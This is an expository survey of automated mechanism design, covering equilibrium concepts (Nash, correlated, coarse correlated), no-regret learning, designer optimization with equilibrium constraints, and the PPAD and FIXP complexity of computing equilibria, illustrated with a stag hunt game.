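# Automated Design of Multi-Agent Interactions with Desirable Equilibria

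## Games, equilibria and the designer's problem

Automated design of multi-agent interactions uses computers to choose the rules of a game so that self-interested players reach an outcome the designer wants. The players may be people, firms or programs, and the rules may be a tax schedule, an auction format, an employment contract or the reward signal of a learning program. Economists have long done this by hand, calling it mechanism design. Thoma, Piliouras and Marris (2026), in *Deep Incentive Design with Differentiable Equilibrium Blocks*, credit the automated version to Vincent Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm, who proposed in 2002 that a computer should design a mechanism for each specific problem.

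The designer sets the rules of the game. Those rules can change the rewards for the players' moves but cannot choose the moves, so every design depends on a prediction of how the players will respond. The standard prediction is an equilibrium, a pattern of play in which no player can gain by being the only one to change strategy. Game theorists define equilibrium in several ways, and the choice of definition affects both what a designer can compute and what learning players can reach.

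### A stag hunt

One small game illustrates most of the ideas. In the *Discourse on Inequality*, Rousseau describes hunters after a deer, each of whom has to stay at his post, and supposes that a hare runs past one of them. In *The Stag Hunt*, Skyrms (2001) reduced the story to two hunters and three payoffs: 4 for a share of the deer, 3 for a hare, and 0 for hunting the deer alone. The table below divides these payoffs by 4, which leaves every comparison between them unchanged. Each cell lists the payoff to the hunter who picks the row, then the payoff to the hunter who picks the column.

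| | Stag | Hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Stag** | 1, 1 | 0, 0.75 |
| **Hare** | 0.75, 0 | 0.75, 0.75 |

A game consists of a set of players, a set of actions for each player, and a payoff to each player for every combination of actions. A player may also randomize by using a mixed strategy, which assigns a probability to each action. A best response is a strategy that earns the highest expected payoff against the other players' strategies.

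Suppose the other hunter plays Stag with probability $q$. Then Stag yields $q \times 1 + (1-q)\times 0 = q$ on average, while Hare yields 0.75 for certain. Stag is the best response when $q$ is above 0.75, and Hare is the best response when it is below. At 0.75 the two actions have the same expected payoff, so any mixture of them is a best response.

Nash (1951), in *Non-Cooperative Games*, defined an equilibrium point as a set of strategies, one per player, each of which is a best response to the rest. The stag hunt has three equilibria. Both hunters playing Stag is one, because a hunter who switches drops from 1 to 0.75. Both playing Hare is another, because a hunter who switches drops from 0.75 to 0. In the third, each hunter plays Stag with probability 0.75. Nash also stated that an equilibrium strategy puts probability only on best responses, so a hunter who randomizes must be indifferent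 between Stag and Hare, which happens only when the other hunter plays Stag with probability 0.75. There are no other equilibria, because a hunter whose opponent doesn't randomize has a single best response and so won't randomize either.

The mixed equilibrium is poor because each hunter earns 0.75 on average, the same as if both had hunted hares. Both hunt the stag 9 times in 16, both hunt hares once in 16, and in the other 6 cases the one who hunts the stag gets nothing.

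Both hunters are better off if both choose Stag, but this does not guarantee that they will. Skyrms points out that a hunter who thinks the other is equally likely to choose Stag or Hare should choose Hare, because Stag is then worth 0.5 in the scaled payoffs, less than Hare. Reaching the better equilibrium takes what Skyrms calls "a measure of trust".

### Nash, correlated and coarse correlated equilibrium

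Write $u_i(a)$ for player $i$'s payoff when the players take the joint action $a = (a_1,\dots,a_n)$, and $a_{-i}$ for the actions of everyone except $i$. A prediction of play is a probability distribution $\sigma$ over joint actions. It is a Nash equilibrium if the players randomize independently, so that $\sigma(a)=\sigma_1(a_1)\times\dots\times\sigma_n(a_n)$, and if no player $i$ gains by switching to a fixed action $b$:

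$$\sum_{a}\sigma(a)\,\big[u_i(b,a_{-i})-u_i(a)\big]\;\le\;0 \quad\text{for every } i \text{ and } b. \tag{1}$$

Nash proved that every game with finitely many players and actions has at least one.

Independence is a real restriction, since players often share a signal. Robert Aumann's correlated equilibrium, from 1974, drops it. Hart and Mas-Colell, in *A Simple Adaptive Procedure Leading to Correlated Equilibrium*, describe the idea with a referee, here called a mediator, who draws a joint action from $\sigma$ and tells each player privately which action to take. Everyone knows $\sigma$, but each player hears only one part of the draw. The distribution is a correlated equilibrium if obeying is always a best response to the others' obedience, whatever the recommendation $a_i$ turns out to be:

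$$\sum_{a_{-i}}\sigma(a_i,a_{-i})\,\big[u_i(b,a_{-i})-u_i(a_i,a_{-i})\big]\;\le\;0 \quad\text{for every } i,\ a_i \text{ and } b. \tag{2}$$

In the stag hunt, a mediator could toss a coin and recommend Stag to both hunters on heads and Hare to both on tails. If the other hunter obeys, a hunter told "Stag" earns 1 by obeying and 0.75 by switching, while a hunter told "Hare" earns 0.75 by obeying and nothing by switching. Each hunter earns 0.875 on average when both obey. No pair of independent strategies produces this distribution of outcomes.

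*Learning (Coarse)-Correlated Equilibria in General-Sum Games* (Barakat, 2025) works through an example with two drivers who must each choose whether to stop or drive on. A driver who stops gets 0, a driver who drives on while the other stops gets 1, and each gets −5 if they crash. A traffic light that gives green to one driver and red to the other, each way half the time, is a correlated equilibrium with an average payoff of 0.5 per driver. Without a light, the only equilibrium in which both drivers use the same strategy has each drive on one time in six, and their average payoff is 0.

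Coarse correlated equilibrium, which Hervé Moulin and Jean-Philippe Vial introduced in 1978, keeps inequality (1) but lets $\sigma$ be any distribution. Before receiving a recommendation, the player compares committing to follow it with committing to one fixed action. According to *Correlated optimin* (2026), this timing is the only difference between correlated equilibrium and coarse correlated equilibrium.

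The three sets nest. A Nash equilibrium is a correlated equilibrium because, when the players randomize independently, a recommendation carries no information about what the others will do, and a best response before hearing it is still one afterwards. A correlated equilibrium is a coarse one because adding up inequality (2) over all the recommendations a player might receive gives inequality (1). So

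$$\text{Nash}\;\subseteq\;\text{correlated}\;\subseteq\;\text{coarse correlated}.$$

*Small-Support Approximate Correlated Equilibria* (2013) notes that the last two sets coincide when each player has two actions. In the stag hunt, committing to Stag differs from obeying only when the recommendation is Hare, so both conditions cover the same departures and a designer can ignore the distinction.

In larger games, a coarse correlated equilibrium can consist entirely of dominated actions. One action dominates another if it gives a strictly higher payoff whatever the other players do, and it is dominant if it dominates every other action the player has. (If its payoff is at least as high in every case, it is weakly dominant, which is usually what people mean when they call honest bidding a dominant strategy in an auction.) Neither Stag nor Hare is dominant. Suppose each hunter also has the actions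 Late Stag and Late Hare, which are dominated because they work like the originals except that the hunter who sets out late loses 0.1. Suppose the mediator recommends Late Stag to both hunters half the time and Late Hare to both the other half. Obeying earns $0.875 - 0.1 = 0.775$, while committing in advance to Hare earns 0.75 and committing to Stag earns 0.5. This is a coarse correlated equilibrium, although the hunters take only dominated actions. It is not a correlated equilibrium, since a hunter who hears "Late Stag" gains 0.1 by leaving on time. The construction adapts an example from *No-regret Dynamics and Fictitious Play* (Viossat and Zapechelnyuk, 2012).

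*Axioms for Correlated Equilibrium* (Brandl, 2026) shows that correlated equilibrium is the only concept that meets a short list of consistency requirements and never recommends a dominated action. Coarse correlated equilibrium can recommend dominated actions, but it meets a weaker condition: if a player has a dominant action, it recommends that action. This is because committing to the dominant action beats any distribution that sometimes recommends something else. Nash, correlated and coarse correlated equilibrium therefore predict the same behaviour for that player, and the designer doesn't need to know which of them is right.

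Numerical methods seldom satisfy these inequalities exactly, and so most of the work on automated design uses relaxed versions. Replacing the 0 in inequality (1) by a small number $\varepsilon$ gives an $\varepsilon$-Nash or an $\varepsilon$-coarse correlated equilibrium, in which no deviation gains more than $\varepsilon$. For correlated equilibrium there are two conventions. Hart and Mas-Colell, like Thoma and colleagues, put $\varepsilon$ on the right of inequality (2) and so limit the gain from each single swap of $b$ for $a_i$. Barakat's definition lets the player choose a whole rule $\varphi$ in advance, with a replacement for every recommendation, and its relaxed form limits the total gain:

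$$\sum_a \sigma(a)\,\big[u_i(\varphi(a_i),a_{-i})-u_i(a)\big]\;\le\;\varepsilon \quad\text{for every } i \text{ and } \varphi.$$

The conventions agree at $\varepsilon=0$. Above zero they can differ by a factor of up to the number of actions, because the gains from many small swaps add up. The relaxed sets nest at the same $\varepsilon$ with whole rules, since "always play $b$" is one of the rules, but they may not with single swaps. Values of $\varepsilon$ from papers that use different conventions may therefore not be directly comparable.

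### Learning regret

Players who meet repeatedly share a history, and if they learn from it, their actions can become correlated even without a mediator's recommendations.

Let $a^t$ be the joint action in round $t$. After $T$ rounds, player $i$'s learning regret is the amount by which the best single fixed action would have beaten what the player actually earned, with the others' actions as they were:

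$$\mathrm{Reg}_i(T)=\max_b\;\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[u_i(b,a^t_{-i})-u_i(a^t)\big].$$

A no-regret learner is a player whose average regret, $\mathrm{Reg}_i(T)/T$, tends to zero (or falls below it) as the number of rounds grows, whatever the other players do. James Hannan showed in 1957 that such learners exist. One simple example picks each action with probability proportional to the regret for not having played it.

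The link to equilibrium takes one line. Let $\sigma_T(a)$ be the fraction of the first $T$ rounds in which the players took joint action $a$. Sorting the rounds by joint action turns the average regret into

$$\frac{\mathrm{Reg}_i(T)}{T}=\max_b\sum_a \sigma_T(a)\,\big[u_i(b,a_{-i})-u_i(a)\big],$$

and the right-hand side is the left-hand side of inequality (1) at its largest. So if every player's average regret is at most $\varepsilon$, the record of play is an $\varepsilon$-coarse correlated equilibrium. When all players are no-regret learners, their average play approaches the coarse correlated set.

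The theorem describes only average play. Two hunters who both play Stag on odd days and Hare on even days earn 0.875 on average, more than either fixed action would have earned them, so they have no regret, though their behaviour never settles. The theorem also guarantees convergence only to a set, not to a particular point in it. *Equilibria under Dynamic Benchmark Consistency in Non-Stationary Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) confirms that every coarse correlated equilibrium can arise from some combination of no-regret learners. This guarantee is weak for a designer who wants to know what will happen. Viossat and Zapechelnyuk make the same point, noting that convergence to this set may not even rule out dominated actions.

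Some learning rules do better than the guarantee. Viossat and Zapechelnyuk prove that in two-player games a large family of no-regret rules, including the proportional one above, abandons strictly dominated actions in the long run. Hart and Mas-Colell use a finer measure, in which a player who last played action $j$ computes, for each alternative $k$, how much higher past payoffs would have been with $k$ in place of $j$ every time. The player then switches to $k$ with a probability proportional to that gain, and otherwise repeats $j$. If everyone follows this procedure, average play approaches the smaller set of correlated equilibria. Hart and Mas-Colell answer "definitely 'no'" to the question of whether such simple procedures can always reach a Nash equilibrium, partly because the shared history keeps the players from acting independently.

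### Choosing the game

Ordinary game analysis starts from a game and works out how people will play it. The designer starts from the play that would be desirable and looks for a game that produces it. Let $\theta$ stand for everything the designer controls and $G(\theta)$ for the game that results. Thoma and colleagues write the problem as

$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{\omega}\big[\mathcal{L}(\theta,\sigma^*;\omega)\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sigma^*\in \mathrm{Eq}\big(G(\theta;\omega)\big).$$

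Here $\omega$ is the context, such as a particular group of bidders or a particular firm's workers. $\mathrm{Eq}$ is the set of equilibria under the designer's chosen equilibrium concept, and $\mathcal{L}$ is the designer's loss, such as the negative of the players' total payoff. The designer takes an expectation because they want one policy that handles many cases. For a single fixed case, the expectation drops out and the problem takes the form in *Inducing Equilibria via Incentives* (2021), which is to choose $\theta$ to minimize $f(\theta,x_*)$, where $x_*$ is an equilibrium under $\theta$.

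Many policy questions have this structure. In taxation, $\theta$ is the rate schedule, and the players decide how much to work or trade. In a team contract, $\theta$ sets what each worker receives for each result, and the workers choose their effort. In an auction, $\theta$ is the rule that turns bids into winners and payments. For learning programs, $\theta$ can be a reward function or a bonus added to an existing one. In road pricing, $\theta$ is the set of tolls, and the equilibrium is the drivers' choice of routes.

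Optimization theorists call such a problem a mathematical program (an optimization problem) with equilibrium constraints, or MPEC. One of its constraints is that $\sigma^*$ solve the players' own problem, which changes whenever $\theta$ does, whereas the constraints in a typical program are equations or inequalities known in advance, such as a budget. Wang (2026) lists the difficulties this causes in *Introduction to Mathematical Programming with Equilibrium Constraints (MPECs) and Bilevel Optimization*. Equilibrium conditions are either-or conditions. In the stag hunt, for example, each action of each hunter must either have probability zero or be a best response. These four conditions allow up to 16 combinations, and each added condition doubles that number. The designer therefore searches a region made of many pieces, which is typically not convex, so a search by small improvements can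 stop at a point that is only locally best.

The stag hunt also shows a gap in the formula. Suppose a village pays $\theta$ to any hunter who plays Stag and wants to maximize the total value of the catch, not counting the payments. At $\theta = 0.25$ Stag earns $q + 0.25$, so the hunters are indifferent at $q = 0.5$. There are still three equilibria. The catch is worth 2 if both play Stag, 1.5 if both play Hare, and 1.25 in the mixed equilibrium. The constraint $\sigma^*\in\mathrm{Eq}$ doesn't determine which of these is the value of setting $\theta = 0.25$. Wang distinguishes an optimistic reading, in which the players choose the equilibrium the designer likes best, from a pessimistic one, in which they choose the one it likes least. An optimistic village values the subsidy at 2, the same as with no subsidy. A pessimistic village values it at 1.25, down from 1.5 without the subsidy, because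 each hunter now plays Stag less often in the mixed equilibrium. *Inducing Equilibria via Incentives* deals with the ambiguity by first treating only games with a single equilibrium, and later adding a term to the players' costs so that its method applies to the rest.

The designer faces three difficulties. First, equilibria can be hard to compute. Finding a Nash equilibrium is among the hardest problems in PPAD, a class of search problems that always have a solution but that nobody knows a fast general method for solving. Second, a game can have several equilibria, and eliminating a bad one may cost the designer money. Third, players who learn may never settle at any equilibrium, because even their average play can cycle, as in a game with three actions per player that Viossat and Zapechelnyuk discuss.

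## Why equilibria are hard to compute

The simplest way to find an equilibrium of a two-player game is to guess the support of each player's strategy, which is the set of actions the strategy gives positive probability. Goldberg (2011) notes in *A Survey of PPAD-Completeness for Computing Nash Equilibria* that anyone who knows both supports can find the probabilities with a linear program, a list of linear equations and inequalities that a computer can solve quickly even with many thousands of unknowns. Each player's probabilities must give the other player the same payoff from every action in the other player's support, and no higher payoff from any action outside it. In the stag hunt, each hunter has three possible supports (Stag, Hare or both), so there are nine pairs of supports, three of which give an equilibrium.

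Guessing supports takes exponential time. A player with $n$ actions has $2^n-1$ supports, so a 16-by-16 game has $(2^{16}-1)^2$ pairs of supports, about 4.3 billion, and a 50-by-50 game has about $10^{30}$. Computer scientists call a problem tractable if some algorithm solves it in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps is at most some fixed power of the input length. Cleverer methods exist, but nobody has found one that runs in polynomial time on every game, and there are good reasons to think that nobody will.

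### Why NP-completeness is the wrong measure

The usual evidence that a problem is intractable is a proof that it is NP-complete. NP contains the problems whose proposed solutions a computer can check in polynomial time, and the NP-complete problems are the hardest among them. The standard example is satisfiability, which asks whether some assignment of true and false to the variables makes a logical formula true. To prove that another problem is as hard, researchers give a reduction, which is a quick way to translate any formula into an instance of that problem and translate the solution back.

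Nimrod Megiddo showed that satisfiability almost certainly cannot be reduced to finding a Nash equilibrium. Suppose a reduction turned every formula into a game, so that any equilibrium of the game revealed whether the formula was satisfiable. The game for an unsatisfiable formula would still have an equilibrium, because every game does, and that equilibrium would be a short, checkable proof that no assignment satisfies the formula. If every unsatisfiable formula had such a proof, NP would equal co-NP, which Goldberg says complexity theorists consider almost as unlikely as P = NP.

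Describing how hard it is to compute an equilibrium requires a measure of difficulty for problems that always have a solution. In the 1990s, Christos Papadimitriou classified such problems by the argument that proves a solution exists. The relevant class for equilibria is PPAD ("polynomial parity argument on a directed graph"), whose defining problem is End of the Line.

An instance consists of two circuits, $S$ (successor) and $P$ (predecessor), that each map $n$-bit strings to $n$-bit strings. An arrow runs from $v$ to $w$ whenever $S(v)=w$ and $P(w)=v$. Each string then has at most one arrow in and one arrow out, so the arrows form separate lines and loops. The all-zeros string has an arrow out and none in, so it starts a line. That line must stop somewhere, so at least one other end exists. The task is to find any end of any line except the all-zeros string.

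With three bits, the arrows might run 000 → 101 → 011 on one line and 110 → 010 on another. The strings 011, 110 and 010 are all correct answers, and checking the eight possible strings is enough to find them. With 100 bits there are about $10^{30}$ strings, and the circuits give the neighbours of only one string at a time. Checking every string takes exponential time, and so can following the line from its start.

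A problem belongs to PPAD if it reduces to End of the Line in polynomial time. It is PPAD-complete if End of the Line also reduces to it. Finding a Nash equilibrium of a two-player game belongs to PPAD because of an algorithm that Carlton Lemke and Joseph Howson published in 1964. The algorithm drops one of the equilibrium conditions and steps between pairs of strategies that meet all the others. In a game without certain kinds of ties, each such pair has at most two neighbours, so the pairs form lines and loops. One line starts at an artificial point where neither player plays anything, and every other end of a line is an equilibrium. The algorithm follows the line that starts at the artificial point, and in some games that line is exponentially long.

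PPAD-completeness is weaker evidence of hardness than NP-completeness, as Goldberg concedes. If P equalled NP, all problems in PPAD would be easy, but they could be easy even if P did not equal NP. The main argument that PPAD is hard is that End of the Line allows arbitrary circuits, and nobody knows a general way to find out what a circuit does except by running it.

### How a game can simulate a circuit

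The hard direction is reducing End of the Line to the problem of finding a Nash equilibrium. End of the Line is defined by circuits, but a payoff table contains none, so the proof has to construct them from the players' incentives.

In a game where each player has two actions, 0 and 1, the probability $p_u$ that player $u$ plays 1 can act like the voltage on a wire. Adding a helper player $w$ can make another player's probability, $p_v$, equal $p_u$. The helper earns 1 for playing 1 when $u$ plays 1, and earns 1 for playing 0 when $v$ plays 1. Player $v$ earns 1 for matching the helper's action. If $p_v$ were less than $p_u$, the helper's only best response would be 1, so $v$'s only best response would also be 1. Then $p_v$ would equal 1, which can't be less than $p_u$. If $p_v$ were greater than $p_u$, the same reasoning would force $p_v$ to 0, which can't be greater than $p_u$. So $p_v=p_u$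 at every equilibrium.

Other gates need only small changes. If the helper's payoff for playing 1 is the number of players among $a$ and $b$ who play 1, then $p_v=\min(p_a+p_b,1)$, which is addition capped at 1. A player who earns $p_a$ on average from action 0 and $p_b$ from action 1 plays 1 if $p_b$ is larger, which gives a comparison gate. Much of the technical work in the proofs deals with near-ties, where the comparing player may do anything.

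In the last step, one draws the lines of an End of the Line instance inside a cube and defines a continuous function $F$ from the cube to itself whose fixed points, where $F(x)=x$, occur only near the ends of lines. One then builds $F$ out of gate players and connects its outputs to its inputs. At an equilibrium every gate works correctly, so the values on the wires satisfy $x=F(x)$, and one can read an end of a line from them.

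This construction uses a game with many players, each of whom interacts with only a few others. Constantinos Daskalakis, Paul Goldberg and Papadimitriou reduced it to a game with four players, each of whom chooses on behalf of many of the original players. To stop any of the four from neglecting some of the players they represent, the proof adds a large version of matching pennies, a game in which one player wins by matching the other's choice. In its only equilibrium, both players randomize evenly over all the options.

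### The hardness theorems

Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou thus proved that finding a Nash equilibrium is PPAD-complete with four or more players, and two pairs of researchers soon separately extended the proof to three. *Settling the Complexity of Computing Two-Player Nash Equilibria* (Chen, Deng and Teng, 2007) then proved that the two-player case is PPAD-complete too. Many had expected this case to be easier, because a two-player game with rational payoffs always has an equilibrium with rational probabilities, and because a key step of the earlier proofs failed with only two players. The new proof encodes the values on the wires directly in the probabilities of the two players' mixed strategies, without an intermediate game among many players.

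A designer would usually accept an $\varepsilon$-equilibrium, but finding one can still be hard. Chen and colleagues proved that, with payoffs scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the problem remains PPAD-complete when $\varepsilon$ is $n^{-c}$, for any constant $c>0$. No algorithm can therefore find an $\varepsilon$-equilibrium in time polynomial in both $n$ and $1/\varepsilon$, unless every problem in PPAD can be solved in polynomial time.

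For a constant $\varepsilon$, however, Richard Lipton, Evangelos Markakis and Aranyak Mehta gave an algorithm in 2003 that takes $n^{O(\log n/\varepsilon^2)}$ steps. If one draws about $\log n/\varepsilon^2$ actions at random from each player's equilibrium strategy and lets the player mix them in equal shares, the result is probably an $\varepsilon$-equilibrium, so the algorithm can find one by trying every sample of that size. Theorists call this running time quasi-polynomial because the exponent grows only logarithmically with $n$. The algorithm is of little practical use. With 100 actions per player and $\varepsilon=0.1$, the exponent is about 460 even before the hidden constant, and the bound far exceeds the roughly $10^{60}$ pairs of supports that brute force would try.

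*Settling the complexity of computing approximate two-player Nash equilibria* (Rubinstein, 2016) shows that this algorithm is close to the best possible, assuming the "exponential time hypothesis for PPAD". The hypothesis is that End of the Line takes time exponential in the size of its circuits, up to logarithmic factors in the exponent. If it holds, then for some constant $\varepsilon>0$, finding an $\varepsilon$-equilibrium takes $n^{\log^{1-o(1)}n}$ steps.

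The assumption is named after the original exponential time hypothesis, that satisfiability with three variables per clause takes $2^{\delta n}$ steps for some fixed $\delta>0$. In October 2026 OpenAI reported a refutation of the original. The improvement is tiny. On formulas where the number of clauses is proportional to $n$, the new algorithm takes $2^{O(n/\sqrt{\log n})}$ steps. Dias and Lima (2026) worked out the constants for such formulas in *Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation* and found that the proof guarantees no gain over trying every assignment for any formula small enough to write down. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Hardness Amplification for Approximate Nash Equilibrium with Constantly Many Players* that the PPAD version survives because its logarithmic factors already allow for savings of this size. If the original is false, the analogy gives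 the PPAD version less support, but Rubinstein's theorem still holds under it.

Rubinstein's $\varepsilon$ is a small, unspecified constant. The best polynomial-time guarantee for two players is an $\varepsilon$ of about 0.3095, which Dongchen Li and Hanyu Li reached in 2026. At that value, a player may be giving up almost a third of the payoff range. Nobody knows where between these two values the problem turns from hard to easy.

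With more players, hardness results close the gap. Deng and colleagues prove that for every $\varepsilon$ below 1 there is a fixed number of players at which finding an $\varepsilon$-equilibrium takes quasi-polynomial time, again under the PPAD hypothesis. Since payoffs lie between 0 and 1, every set of strategies is a 1-equilibrium, so almost any guarantee is hard. Their proof turns a hard game into a larger one whose average payoff is close to 0 whatever the players do. If the players' strategies in the larger game don't reveal an approximate equilibrium of the original, every player can gain nearly 1 by deviating. Strategies from which no player can gain 0.99 therefore reveal an approximate equilibrium of the original game.

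Exact equilibria raise a separate difficulty with three or more players. Nash found a three-player game with rational payoffs whose equilibria are all irrational, so no computer can write one down exactly using fractions. To classify such problems, Kousha Etessami and Mihalis Yannakakis introduced FIXP, the class of problems that amount to solving $x=F(x)$ for a function $F$ made of arithmetic operations, including multiplication. The review *Equilibria, Fixed Points, and Complexity Classes* (Yannakakis, 2008) gives Nash equilibrium as a typical complete problem for FIXP when there are three or more players, and for PPAD when there are two. The classes differ because an action's expected payoff against one opponent is linear in that opponent's probabilities, while against two it involves products of probabilities. If $F$ must be piecewise linear, FIXP shrinks to exactly PPAD.

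Shimizu (2026), in *FIXP-Completeness in Second-Price Auctions*, proved that computing an exact equilibrium is also FIXP-complete in three models of advertising auctions where software bids under a budget or a required return. A designer who works numerically will settle for a small $\varepsilon$, but a small $\varepsilon$ doesn't mean that play is close to an exact equilibrium. If one action always earns a player 1 and another always earns 0.99, a player who chooses the second every time is within 0.01 of a best response but never plays the best action. The designer's loss may depend heavily on which action the player chooses.

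### Letting some players fail

In a simulation with thousands of agents, a designer might accept that a few of them play badly. Yakov Babichenko, Papadimitriou and Aviad Rubinstein conjectured in 2016 that equilibria would still be hard to compute. Their PCP-for-PPAD conjecture concerns the circuits with loops that the hardness proofs use. *Fixed Sets and the Hardness of Computing Correlated Equilibria* (2026) formulates the conjecture as the claim that, for some positive constants $\tau$ and $\gamma$, it is PPAD-hard to find values that satisfy all but a fraction $\gamma$ of the gates, each to within a tolerance $\tau$. The name comes from the PCP theorem ("probabilistically checkable proofs"), which implies that for some NP-complete problems it is hard even to satisfy nearly all the constraints.

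The conjecture is equivalent to a claim about games with many players, in which each player's payoff is a sum of payoffs from two-player interactions. The claim is that it is PPAD-hard to find strategies at which all but a small fraction of the players are close to a best response. The fraction has to be small because the circuit problem becomes easy above certain values. *Tight Inapproximability for Generalized Circuits* (2026) calculates such values for several kinds of gate.

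For years researchers used the conjecture mainly as an assumption. In *Fisher Markets with Approximately Optimal Bundles*, Deligkas, Hollender and colleagues (2026) note two objections to results that rely on it. The conjecture might be false, or it might be unnecessary, as it was for Rubinstein's theorem, which was proved without it. To answer the second objection, they studied markets in which each buyer accepts any bundle of goods worth at least a fraction $1-\delta$ of the best affordable one. They showed that for a broad class of such markets, finding an equilibrium is PPAD-hard at some constant $\delta$ if and only if the conjecture is true.

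OpenAI addressed the first complaint in a preprint dated 25 September 2026, which reports a proof of the stronger form of the conjecture, where the circuit is only slightly longer than the problem it encodes. The proof would make the results that depend on the conjecture unconditional, but papers written that autumn still list the conjecture as an assumption. *Exploring the Tractability Frontier of Hylland–Zeckhauser Models* (Panageas, Shein and colleagues, 2026) assumes it when analyzing a scheme that could assign students to dormitory rooms. Each student gets the same budget of artificial money to spend on chances of getting each room. If the conjecture holds, finding prices that balance supply and demand, even up to a small constant error, is PPAD-hard when every student rates every room 0, 1 or one fixed value in between.

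### Finding a good equilibrium

All these theorems concern finding any equilibrium, but a designer usually wants to know about one with a particular property. Such an equilibrium may not exist, so Megiddo's argument does not apply. Goldberg reports that finding an equilibrium that guarantees the players a certain payoff is NP-complete. A typical proof turns a formula into a game that always has one poor equilibrium, and has a good one exactly when the formula is satisfiable. An algorithm that finds some equilibrium can always return the poor one, which does not show whether the formula is satisfiable.

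Under the optimistic reading of the designer's problem, the players choose the equilibrium the designer likes best. Evaluating a single setting of the rules can then mean solving an NP-hard problem. In online advertising, for example, an advertiser with a limited budget can use pacing, which multiplies all its bids by one factor so that the money lasts. Vincent Conitzer and colleagues, whose work Shimizu cites, showed that when winners pay the second-highest bid, finding the pacing equilibrium with the highest welfare or revenue is NP-hard.

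Another way to single out an equilibrium is to name the procedure that finds it. The Lemke–Howson algorithm stops at one definite equilibrium for each choice of the condition it drops. Predicting that equilibrium is PSPACE-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory and no limit on time, a class that contains all of NP. Similarly, in End of the Line, finding the far end of the line that starts at all zeros is much harder than finding any end. So there is probably no shortcut that gives the algorithm's answer without following its path.

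A third possibility is to ask for an equilibrium with the right index. In a two-player game without ties of the kind mentioned above, every equilibrium has an index of +1 or −1, and the indices add up to +1. In the stag hunt, the equilibria where both hunters play Stag or both play Hare have index +1, and the mixed one has index −1. Under a broad family of learning dynamics, an isolated equilibrium can attract nearby play only if its index is +1, although an index of +1 doesn't guarantee this.

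*Finding a Positive Index Nash Equilibrium is PPADS-Complete* (Kontogiannis, Panageas and colleagues, September 2026) showed that finding an equilibrium of index +1 is complete for PPADS. PPADS is the variant of PPAD in which only a sink, an end with an arrow in and none out, counts as an answer. Each line of the Lemke–Howson algorithm runs from an equilibrium of index −1 (or from the artificial starting point) to one of index +1, so the equilibria of index +1 are the sinks. PPADS contains PPAD, and nobody has shown that the two are equal, so requiring index +1 may make the problem strictly harder. The Lemke–Howson algorithm needs no extra steps to meet this requirement, because the line from the artificial starting point always ends at an equilibrium of index +1. The result also answers a question that Daskalakis asked in 2019, whether PPADS has a natural complete problem whose input contains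 neither a circuit nor a computer program.

### Where linear programming is enough

In a two-player zero-sum game, one player's gain is the other's loss, and this removes the difficulty. Roughgarden (2017), in *Barbados Lectures on Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics*, derives the method from John von Neumann's minimax theorem. Let $A_{ij}$ be the row player's payoff when the players choose row $i$ and column $j$. The row player looks for probabilities $x_i$ that guarantee as much as possible against the worst column:

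$$\max_{x,v}\; v\quad\text{subject to}\quad v\le\sum_i A_{ij}x_i\ \text{ for every column } j.$$

This is a linear program, and the column player has a matching one. The two programs have the same optimal value, and any pair of optimal solutions, one from each program, is a Nash equilibrium. Each player's payoff is the same in every equilibrium, so a designer who cares only about payoffs also doesn't need to worry about which equilibrium the players reach.

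Correlated equilibria are similarly easy to compute, even in games that are not zero-sum, because the conditions in inequality (2) are linear in the probabilities $\sigma(a)$. A 16-by-16 game has 256 such probabilities and 480 inequalities, which is a small problem for a laptop, whereas a search for a Nash equilibrium may have to check 4.3 billion pairs of supports. Nash equilibrium also requires $\sigma(a)=\sigma_1(a_1)\,\sigma_2(a_2)$, and this product makes the conditions nonlinear. The players' total payoff is linear in $\sigma$ too, so the correlated equilibrium with the highest welfare is as easy to find as any other. This is a strong practical reason for a designer to use a mediator, or to predict play with correlated equilibrium.

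"Polynomial time" here means polynomial in the size of the payoff table, which can be huge. A game with thirty players and two actions each already has about a billion joint actions. Games that unfold over several moves are worse, because a strategy is then a plan that specifies a choice for every situation the player might face. A player with 40 two-way decisions has $2^{40}$ plans, about a trillion, even if a short diagram describes the whole game.

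In a normal-form correlated equilibrium of such a game, the mediator recommends a whole plan to each player before play begins. The difficulty of finding one had been an open question since at least 2008. Cheval, Horn and colleagues partly answered it in *Computing Normal-Form Correlated Equilibria in Extensive-Form Games is in PPAD* (November 2026), for games in which players never forget what they knew or did. Their method first finds an approximate Nash equilibrium, which is a PPAD problem. It then keeps a limited number of the plan combinations that occur in that equilibrium and uses a linear program to find exact probabilities for them. The problem is therefore no harder than PPAD. They also show that it is PPAD-complete if the answer may use only a prescribed number of plan combinations, roughly the square of the game's size. Without that restriction, a polynomial-time algorithm remains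 possible.

Finding a good equilibrium of this kind is far harder. Cheval and colleagues showed earlier in 2026 that deciding whether one exceeds a given total payoff is PSPACE-hard, and Florian Horn then proved it EXPTIME-hard. EXPTIME-hard problems provably have no polynomial-time algorithm, so this result, unlike the PPAD theorems, doesn't depend on an unproved assumption. A designer can avoid part of the problem by having the mediator reveal each recommendation only when the player reaches the relevant decision, because an equilibrium can then be found in polynomial time. Approximate versions of the whole-plan equilibrium are also easy to compute for any fixed tolerance.

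Correlation also stops helping in stochastic games, where the players' actions affect both their payoffs and the state they face next. Many learning programs play such games, often using stationary strategies, which depend only on the current state. If only one player moves in each state, a mediator who makes a fresh draw in every state has nothing to correlate, so a stationary coarse correlated equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium. Deligkas and colleagues list two papers from 2023 that show such equilibria are PPAD-hard to approximate, one of them with only two players. Both results assume the PCP-for-PPAD conjecture, though the proof OpenAI has reported would remove that assumption.

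### Are hard games rare?

Hardness theorems concern the worst-case games of each size, which a designer may never encounter. Similarly, the simplex method for linear programs takes exponential time in the worst case but is usually fast in practice.

Results on random games support the objection. Imre Bárány, Santosh Vempala and Adrian Vetta proved that if the payoffs of a two-player game are independent random draws, a simple algorithm usually finds an equilibrium in polynomial time. Such a game probably has an equilibrium in which each player uses only two actions, so it makes sense to try small supports first. A 16-by-16 game has only 18,496 pairs of supports with one or two actions each. *The Complexity of Sparse Win-Lose Bimatrix Games* (2026) cites a similar result from 2025 for random games in which every payoff is 0 or 1.

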